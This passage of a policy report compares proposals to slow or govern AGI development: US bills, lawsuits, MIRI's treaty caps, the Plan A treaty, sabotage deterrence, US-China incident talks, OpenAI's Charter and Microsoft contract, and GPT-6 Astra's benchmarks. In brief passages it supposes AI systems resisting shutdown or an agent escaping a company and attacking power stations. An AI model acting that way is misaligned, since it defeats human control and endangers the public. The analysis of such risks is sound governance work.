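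The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argued that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI. The November essay still leaves the final question to society, but it relies on standards shared among developers and gives governments no specific role. Without a law, those standards would face the same antitrust risk as any other joint slowdown.

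The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

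The bill's definition of the AI it would ban changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, included AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would call such a system AGI, so this wording would have banned the first general AI system. The release that accompanied the bill, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that exceeds people across most domains. A system that only equals them might now escape the permanent ban. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

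Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having traits the bill would ban. If so, the law would start by removing existing products. The sponsors have partly planned for this, since the new department would oversee destroying any superintelligence and removing dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, from other systems.

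| Proposal | When it would apply | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Strictly from the automation of coding, with trials now | Depending on the option, any frontier training, too much capability research, recent models in AI research, or too much risk | Auditors backed by the federal government |
| Amodei | Each time a company trains or starts using a new frontier model | Early use of a much more capable model on its successors, and capability gains without matching safety | Government agencies and licensed testers |
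| OpenAI | As models reach successive thresholds | AI too far beyond people, and progress without safeguards | Not specified |
| Sanders and Casar | At once | Superintelligence, and advanced development until rules exist | A new federal department |

Sanders and Casar assume that it is still possible to prevent superintelligence. Altman and Brockman expect developers to build it and want to control how far it develops, so their limits would matter most after AGI. The AI Futures Project focuses on the period just before a system that would meet almost any definition of AGI. Amodei assumes only that AI cannot yet build its successors without people. His rules take effect when a company trains or uses a new frontier model, so they would work even without agreement on whether AGI had arrived.

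The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the ban faced long odds in a Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban is closer to what Amodei wants.

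On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. Four of the five defendants are also being sued in Buist, which alleges that they agreed to slow down. A court could order a halt faster than Congress could create a department, but the order would bind only the companies in the case, and the judge would have no government agency to decide when development could safely resume.

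### Captured or hostile regulators

Brivael Le Pogam, the AI entrepreneur who accused Amodei of protecting established companies, also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. The AI Futures Project takes this problem seriously. A minimum share of computing power applies equally to every company, and if an official took a bribe to ignore a violation, the records could expose it. Under a risk cap, an official could punish a disfavoured company by having its models judged dangerous, and the company would find it hard to prove bias. The risk cap tracks danger most closely but is also the easiest rule to abuse, which is a good reason to begin with computing power, particularly under a government that might use AI regulation against its critics.

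Companies can also weaken a law while it is being written. Amodei argues in his essay that states should be free to adopt stricter rules than the federal ones, but a draft law from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state laws, Diario TI notes. Once a law is in force, companies can do little more than comply with its wording. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its actual decisions, and he suspects a determined company could easily game any required risk report. Embedded evaluators would partly address this because they could compare the report with what the company does.

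A friendly regulator may be too small to review every frontier model. OpenAI's June blueprint would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model anyway if the tests missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. ChinaTalk puts the centre's funding at $10 million. Amodei's version gives regulators the power to block releases, but they would need far more staff to use it well.

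### Established companies and new ones

Amodei would exempt everyone below the frontier, in response to the criticism that strict rules favour established companies. The exemption would protect small firms while they remain small, but a newcomer would have to meet all the requirements just as it became a serious competitor.

The 70% customer share could be even harder on newcomers. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily use that much of its computing power to serve them, while a new laboratory with a promising model but few customers might have to leave most of its computers idle. The 5% left for capability research would also preserve existing leads, since 5% of a huge data centre is still a lot. Lawmakers could exempt companies below a certain amount of computing power, but the leaders would probably keep some advantage. How much that matters depends on whether one fears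 a few powerful companies more than a crowded race. In most of the race models, having fewer competitors lowers the risk.

### If China does not slow down

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Chinese companies would slow down too, because they progress partly by training on the output of American models and adopting American algorithms. The United States could use the year to make its systems safer, then speed up again if China came close. The group also says that American companies cannot yet keep a determined government from stealing their models. If they keep developing AI quickly with weak security, China may get the resulting models almost at once.

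Amodei gives a similar estimate of the lead, six to twelve months at most, and would protect it with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. Mowshowitz believes the lead is larger. If any of these estimates is right, the leading country could delay for several months without falling behind. It could do this only once, because after using up its lead it would have to race or fall behind.

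On these figures, the nine-month rule could give Chinese researchers a better AI assistant than their American competitors. A Chinese laboratory six months behind the frontier could use its newest model for research, while an American laboratory would have to use a model nine months old. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days avoids this problem. The AI Futures Project could also avoid it by shortening its rule, but the rule would then slow self-improvement less.

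China might also choose to slow down for its own safety. If it doesn't, the group expects American law to provide about a year of extra time at most, whereas an international agreement, such as the one in its *AI 2040: Plan A*, could provide years or even decades.

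## Treaties and threats between states

A government that expects to win the race to AGI has little reason to sign an agreement to slow it down. Whether states can prevent a race therefore depends first on whether their leaders think racing is in their interest.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for a national race before they attack it. It needs four assumptions:

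- Someone can build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't gains a decisive strategic advantage, because AGI would speed up its economy and science so much that no rival army could resist it.
- A country's safety and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
- At least one rival is racing or is likely to start.

Most American supporters see China as the rival and fear that an authoritarian state would make its rule worldwide and permanent. Amodei and Altman have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win.

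Supporters also argue that slowing AI down could slow safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and may later need them as assistants. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced officials in Washington, added that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to make its systems safe.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this view as numerical payoffs. If neither of two countries races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), although both would prefer getting 3 each to getting 2.

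### The case against

Those payoffs leave out the harm a race does to the countries in it. Suppose each country suffers expected damage of 2 from war or loss of control if one of them races, and 3 if both do. A country that races alone now gets 2, which is less than the 3 it would get if both held back. If both race, each gets −1, but a country that drops out alone gets −2. Each country therefore does best by doing what the other does.

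The damage figures are invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely only on the order of their own payoffs. But the new order fits their conclusion that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race but is otherwise a mistake. Much then depends on the fourth assumption.

Rendall, Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and China's leaders don't talk in public as if they were trying to get there first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that people tied to the United States had constructed almost all of the story that China is racing. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China.

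This evidence covers only public behaviour, and a government in the early stages of a secret programme might behave the same way. It still shows that Americans who state as fact that China is racing are guessing. The guess could also be self-fulfilling, because China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is racing.

Rendall and colleagues warn of three dangers. The simplest is that at most one country can win the race, and it might not be the one that started it.

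A second danger of an AI race is war. A race would push armies to hand more decisions to machines, perhaps even the decision to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments cannot count AI the way they count missiles, so two rivals might each believe they would win a war. A government might also fear that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, and so might strike while its own weapons still worked. Many of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, over which China and the United States might fight anyway.

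The third danger is that people lose control of AI altogether. A race would tempt each side to give up safety for speed. It would also encourage secrecy, which would make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list further risks, such as a winner that uses its AGI to dominate everyone else, or competition that leads people to gradually hand over power to AI. They argue that the risks rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic who rejects one risk still has to address the others. This is a good reply to someone who only doubts that AI will be misaligned, since five independent risks of 5% each give about a 23% chance that at least one occurs. But the risks are not all independent, because a preventive war and domination by the winner both become less likely if nobody believes that AGI brings a decisive advantage.

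The case for racing depends most on that belief. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect spies to erase any lead. If they are right, a country could lose the race and survive, which removes the main reason to race. War would still be a danger, though, because governments act on their beliefs about AI even when they are wrong.

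Aschenbrenner's plan depends on even more conditions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then accept American terms. The US government would also have to use its lead for safety, and the current administration has shown little interest in doing so.

The critics' argument also rests on disputed premises. It assumes that misalignment is likely enough to outweigh the risk of losing, and AI researchers disagree about that. In a 2023 survey, 40% of respondents saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The argument also requires some way to assure each country that the other is holding back, which a treaty is supposed to provide.

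### Capping the size of training runs

The most detailed treaty designs come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built any time soon to escape human control. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI, and rate the risks of each:

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
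|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to stop AI together, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The United States races to dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments leave AI mostly to companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by people who already favoured the first row. Still, it is useful to separate, as that row does, having an "off switch" from deciding to use it. The switch is the inspectors, laws and technology that would let governments stop AI development. A government that sees no need to stop today could want the switch anyway, much as the AI employees asked in their letter for the means of pacing without asking anyone to slow down yet.

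MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes further and would use the switch at once. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. Anyone could train a model using up to 10²² arithmetic operations in total. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and the treaty would ban anything larger. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was behind the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is about four times the limit. People could keep using models that already exist.

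To enforce the cap, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would trace existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the few factories that can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 of them would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. But they would pass the lower threshold in about a week, so the rule that medium-sized runs need approval would be hard to enforce on small clusters.

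Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods compares this with the START nuclear treaty, under which Americans and Russians visited each other's bases. Inspectors could count the chips, look for signs of tampering and leave cameras behind. *Article VII*, a draft article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds measurements of power, heat and network traffic, which can help distinguish training a model from running one. Operators would also declare what their chips had done, and inspectors could repeat some of the work elsewhere to see whether the results matched.

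Counting chips isn't enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under the 10²⁴ cap in a little over four years. A single discovery can also bring years' worth of savings at once, as happened with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

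The treaty would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban is still the least reliable part of the design because new ideas, unlike data centres, don't need a power supply that satellites can see.

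If a country broke the treaty, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work by other means, which could include sabotage. The treaty was meant to make such threats unnecessary, but it would still depend on them if a country refused to stop. Before that point, though, inspectors would have given the other countries evidence, and sanctions would have given the offender time to back down.

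The restrictions have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence, which could take decades. They also want protection against misuse and a cautious project that the whole world can monitor. They concede that until then people would forgo many benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might learn secrets they weren't meant to see. They also concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

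The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues depends on starting early because it mainly controls training, and so assumes that no existing model is dangerous to run. If a model could already automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to watch what everyone did with it, which is far more intrusive than monitoring training. Scher and colleagues thought their draft would have been sufficient in November 2025. Since then, AI has taken over a growing share of the work of building AI, and the same text might no longer be enough.

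A different design would give countries a material reason to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency to certify each country's AI laws and a ban on advanced chip imports by countries without a certificate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty used a similar incentive, giving countries without nuclear weapons access to nuclear power. The ban would have less influence on China, which makes chips of its own. The proposal would also let the United States and its allies train frontier models together, which China could easily see as racing against it.

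### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a treaty that would slow AI development and then let it continue. The group calls the scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, told as a story in which American leaders make only good decisions. In the story, the treaty delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the project, describes an agreement in which the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. They don't need to trust each other. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop.

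The group estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Cheating with ordinary devices would also be hard. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a country would need 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, and it couldn't link that many in secret.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. But if training methods kept improving threefold each year, after about four years the hidden chips could do what the country's whole stock could do at the start. The estimate is therefore plausible only if the treaty also slows research, as Plan A tries to do.

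Plan A would still require companies to publish their research ideas. One reader of the announcement objected that somebody might publish a method so efficient that anyone could build superintelligence on modest hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another reader pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could secretly use it. If superintelligence needs very little hardware, the deal is vulnerable whether the method is published or kept secret.

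This is one reason Plan A doesn't try to halt AI development for as long as possible, and another is that treaties fail. The START agreements lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Plan A therefore sets a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, when systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and keep those systems in data centres from which copying out a model would take decades. The systems then work on alignment. Around 2040, if everyone is convinced that alignment is solved, governments give AI the final say over decisions such as nuclear launches, and superintelligence follows.

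MIRI's treaty would keep the world from reaching AGI, while Plan A would have it reach AGI under joint supervision. The choice between them depends largely on whether people can safely get useful work out of AI that they don't fully trust. If they can't, Plan A relies on the system it is supposed to contain, but if they can, decades of delay would waste the best available help. The AI Futures Project takes the possibility that they can't seriously enough to include a much longer ban as an alternative, which Kokotajlo has said might even be better.

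Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes the most serious objection to the plan. China would like the treaty because it would give China access to American methods and time to catch up, but those are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, China would regard the treaty as containment. Better inspections can't settle this dispute, because it is about which country ends up stronger.

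Kokotajlo has since changed the order of the steps. In an August 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, published by Rodriguez and Cox, he said the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a plan under which the other side would take the greater risk first, and this approach would avoid that. The United States would give up less than it seems to if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, as he believes. But a president would still have to defend regulating first at home before China had promised anything.

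Governments would be unable to reach some agreements even if both sides wanted them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Inspectors can hardly open a drone without learning how an army fights, though they can visit a data centre without learning this.

### Deterrence by sabotage

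States that can't agree might still restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang describe a balance they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, with strikes on its data centres. Since every state expects this, none tries. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could start a nuclear war and survive.

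States could slow AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, which would take much less cooperation than a treaty. Barnett and Scher think this arrangement stays stable only if states can see a good deal of each other's projects and are able to damage them. AI companies would need security that kept out terrorists but still let in foreign spies and saboteurs. A state that took the threat seriously would hide and protect its data centres, making its projects harder for other states to see and damage.

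Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival came to dominate it, and expects to lose 30 to retaliation if it attacks the rival's project. If an attack always worked, it would be worthwhile once the chance that the rival was about to dominate rose above 30%. If an attack worked only half the time, the chance would have to be above 60%. The threat of attack could deter the rival only if both governments roughly agreed on that threshold and on how close the project was to it.

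Foreign governments can see a large data centre from space, but they probably couldn't detect recursive self-improvement or an unreleased model inside it. Rendall and colleagues describe current measurements of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong. Public announcements don't help either. Huang and Brockman said in September that AGI had arrived, and no government is known to have treated this as a reason to attack. Either governments don't believe such statements, or AGI is not the threshold that worries them.

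Nuclear deterrence is easier because it threatens to punish an attack that everyone would notice, whereas a state must sabotage a rival's AI project before it does any harm, based on an estimate of how dangerous it is. An error in that estimate can lead the state to attack an ordinary research project or to recognize a dangerous one too late. The victim may also be unable to tell whether a failed training run was caused by sabotage, an accident or its own AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents this balance of threats as a source of stability, but *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls it "profoundly uneasy" and warns that it could escalate into open war.

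Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear power over something as apparently harmless as training a model. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do the same if a rival's AI had clearly begun to improve itself rapidly. A threat of war is therefore more believable in a crisis than in the years when it could slow AI down gently.

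### The uncertain years before AGI

If the danger comes from not knowing how close a rival is to AGI, a government might try to get through the uncertain period quickly. Sarah Kreps's 2025 essay "Racing toward clarity" argues that accelerating the development of AGI could make relations between states more stable, because once AGI exists, governments can see what it does and stop planning for the worst they can imagine. The essay appeared in a collection on the AGI race from the RAND Corporation and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

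In the same collection, Miles Brundage warned in "Unbridled AI competition invites disaster" that a race would harm safety. Kreps's proposal also assumes that clarity would reassure governments. It might instead show one government that its rival was months from a decisive advantage, which is when Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack becomes most tempting. Before then, doubt also makes war less likely, because politicians who regard superintelligence as science fiction won't start a war to prevent it, though they won't prepare for it either.

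The risk of war is probably highest shortly before AGI, when a government has enough evidence of a rival's progress to be frightened but not enough to know what the rival really has. Racing would bring that period closer and leave less time to prepare for it. Shared measurements and inspections could reduce the uncertainty without speeding up AI development.

### The United States and China in 2026

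Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first dialogue on AI between the two countries under Trump. Ahead of the meeting, in early September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models by training on their output. China rejected the charge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

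When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions. The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", throughout because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". Both terms here mean the technology in general, so the channel can operate before anyone builds a superintelligence in the usual sense.

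Neither government agreed to slow down. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same view, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said AI must always remain under human control, which does not commit China to any specific action. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, complains that China has not set out a clear public agenda for the talks and has left the United States to shape them.

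The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. Sharing test methods is close to what Rendall and colleagues recommend, since neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI. They compare it with how the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

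The hotline would let one country warn another about an accident that could look like an attack. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese power stations, China might take it for sabotage and respond in kind. A prompt warning could prevent that, even if the two countries never sign a treaty, and regardless of which is ahead. But the warning would also reveal to a rival that the sender had lost control of a powerful system, and perhaps how powerful it was, so officials would be tempted to wait until they were sure.

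Clear rules about what to report and how soon would make it harder to delay reporting. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

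## Promises that take effect when general AI arrives

A company can promise to behave differently once AGI is near or exists, but the promise works only if the parties know what triggers it. Someone also has to announce that the moment has come, and whoever does so usually gains or loses money as a result.

OpenAI made two promises of this kind in its early years, one to the public and one in a contract with Microsoft. In 2020 researchers proposed another for every AI company to sign.

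### Stopping to help a rival

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the 2013 race model, a company that keeps this promise leaves the race and no longer minds losing to a careful rival, and both changes usually make the race safer.

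The trigger is a forecast, which makes sense because help after AGI exists would come too late to affect how anyone builds it. But OpenAI makes the forecast itself, and it must also judge that the rival shares its values, is careful enough and is ahead.

For a rival, being ahead of OpenAI may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the rival expects to build AGI in 20 months and OpenAI expects to build it in 22. Both meet the two-year condition, and few boards would abandon their project over a two-month gap that might be a forecasting error. The promise suits a field with one clear leader, but the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

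In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented the promise to assist others "instead of racing with them" as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. On 26 April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for the company and left the promise out. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

That goes further than Altman did. He didn't say that his principles replaced the Charter, and he promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June with the promise in it, so OpenAI has not publicly withdrawn the promise. But Altman now describes something weaker. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. After such a period everyone carries on, whereas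 under the Charter OpenAI would give up its own attempt.

OpenAI shows little sign of expecting to use the older promise. Its president, Greg Brockman, believes the company has already reached AGI. If OpenAI thinks it got there first, it won't step aside for a competitor.

### The contract with Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to become a product company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI chose instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The licence would exclude AGI, so OpenAI's nonprofit board could decide what to do with it without owing it to an investor. The board would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

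This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want a definition that was hard to meet. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

This test makes sense as a repayment term, though it is absurd as a definition of intelligence. OpenAI capped what its investors could earn, so Microsoft would lose its rights only when the technology could pay it in full. The test would still have been hard to apply, because somebody would have had to forecast what the systems could earn rather than count profits already made.

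In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). They named no panel members and published no definition for the panel to apply. The declaration had become less important because Microsoft's licence now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. The companies confirmed in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the definition and the process had not changed (OpenAI, 2026), but they amended the contract again on 27 April.

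| Term | From October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not announced |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

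Press accounts of the April amendment disagree. Willison inferred that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. According to heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*, the companies removed a clause that had let Microsoft end the agreement once OpenAI reached AGI. But the terms the companies described in October 2025 included no such right, and under them Microsoft would have lost its privileges once AGI was reached.

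The companies' statements support Willison on nearly every important point. In identical announcements, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) wrote that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Exclusivity has ended, and the licence expires on a fixed date. The announcements did not explain two smaller terms: the rights to research methods, and a limit on the size of models that Microsoft could build if it used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before a declaration. The contract is private, so either term might still be in it. But Brockman told reporters in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger, according to a report in The New Stack that Siegler quotes. As far as outsiders can tell, a declaration of AGI would now change nothing between the two companies.

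Replacing a vague condition with a fixed date is an improvement for the two businesses because it leaves them less to dispute. The benefit to everyone else is less clear. The original arrangement was supposed to keep AGI under the control of a nonprofit that would use it for the common good. Since the public was not a party to the contract, the two companies could remove that protection once it became inconvenient for both of them. When a contract includes a promise meant to benefit outsiders, an outsider needs the right to object if the parties change it.

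### Sharing a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) develops an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI company would commit in advance to donate a large part of any profits so great that only an economic transformation through AI could explain them. The trigger is the size of the company's profits relative to world economic output, so nobody has to decide whether AGI exists.

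Suppose, with invented rates, that a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 1% of world output, which is now about $1.2 trillion, and 20% of profits between 1% and 10%. If its profits reached 3% of world output, or $3.6 trillion, it would owe 20% of $2.4 trillion, which is $480 billion. For a company that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a year, the expected cost is only $480 million, and it gains the goodwill of its staff and of governments immediately. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign early, while the winner was unknown and the expected cost was low.

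In a race model, the promise helps by making losing less terrible, but the amounts might be too small. The $480 billion is about 13% of the company's profits, while in the worked example of the suicide region, racing at a loss stayed attractive until the loser's share reached about 45%. The comparison is rough because that example concerned two states.

Profit may also come long after a powerful system does. A company could use the system inside its own laboratories for a year, or spend everything it earned on data centres, and report no windfall. A court can collect the money only from a company that still obeys courts, and it is doubtful that a company with a decisive strategic advantage would. The proposal addresses concentrated wealth and would do nothing about a misaligned system.

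OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was the closest thing to a windfall clause at a leading AI company. When OpenAI introduced it in 2019, the first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and the nonprofit would receive everything above that. The restructuring of October 2025 ended the cap, gave investors ordinary shares and left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the company. The nonprofit is better off with this stake if OpenAI does moderately well, but in the extreme case the cap was meant for, it would have received nearly all of the excess. The promise was easy to make in 2019 because hardly anyone expected returns to reach the cap, and it was dropped once investors had reason to think they might.

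### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that at the press briefing Brockman said people might look back on it as the model that marked the arrival of AGI, left users to judge for themselves, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips such models run on, then said AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

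Tech Trenches calculates that the briefing came 129 days after the Microsoft amendment. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, and billions of dollars would have depended on its decision. By September, an executive could say AGI had arrived without anyone having to verify it. Nobody has yet put a declaration of AGI through the kind of verification the companies had designed, though the order of events doesn't establish a motive.

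The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI did not show that GPT-6 Astra met this definition. OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, measures roughly this, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials did not include GDPval results. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version, Astra ranked well below the place its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had held, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. On AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that run across several programs, Astra scored 41.4%, up from 13.3% for Sol. That is a big improvement, but without a human score on the same tasks, it doesn't show whether Astra outperforms people.

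The best evidence for Brockman's claim comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had about 500 members of the public play the games as a baseline. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

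Astra's overall score was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions.

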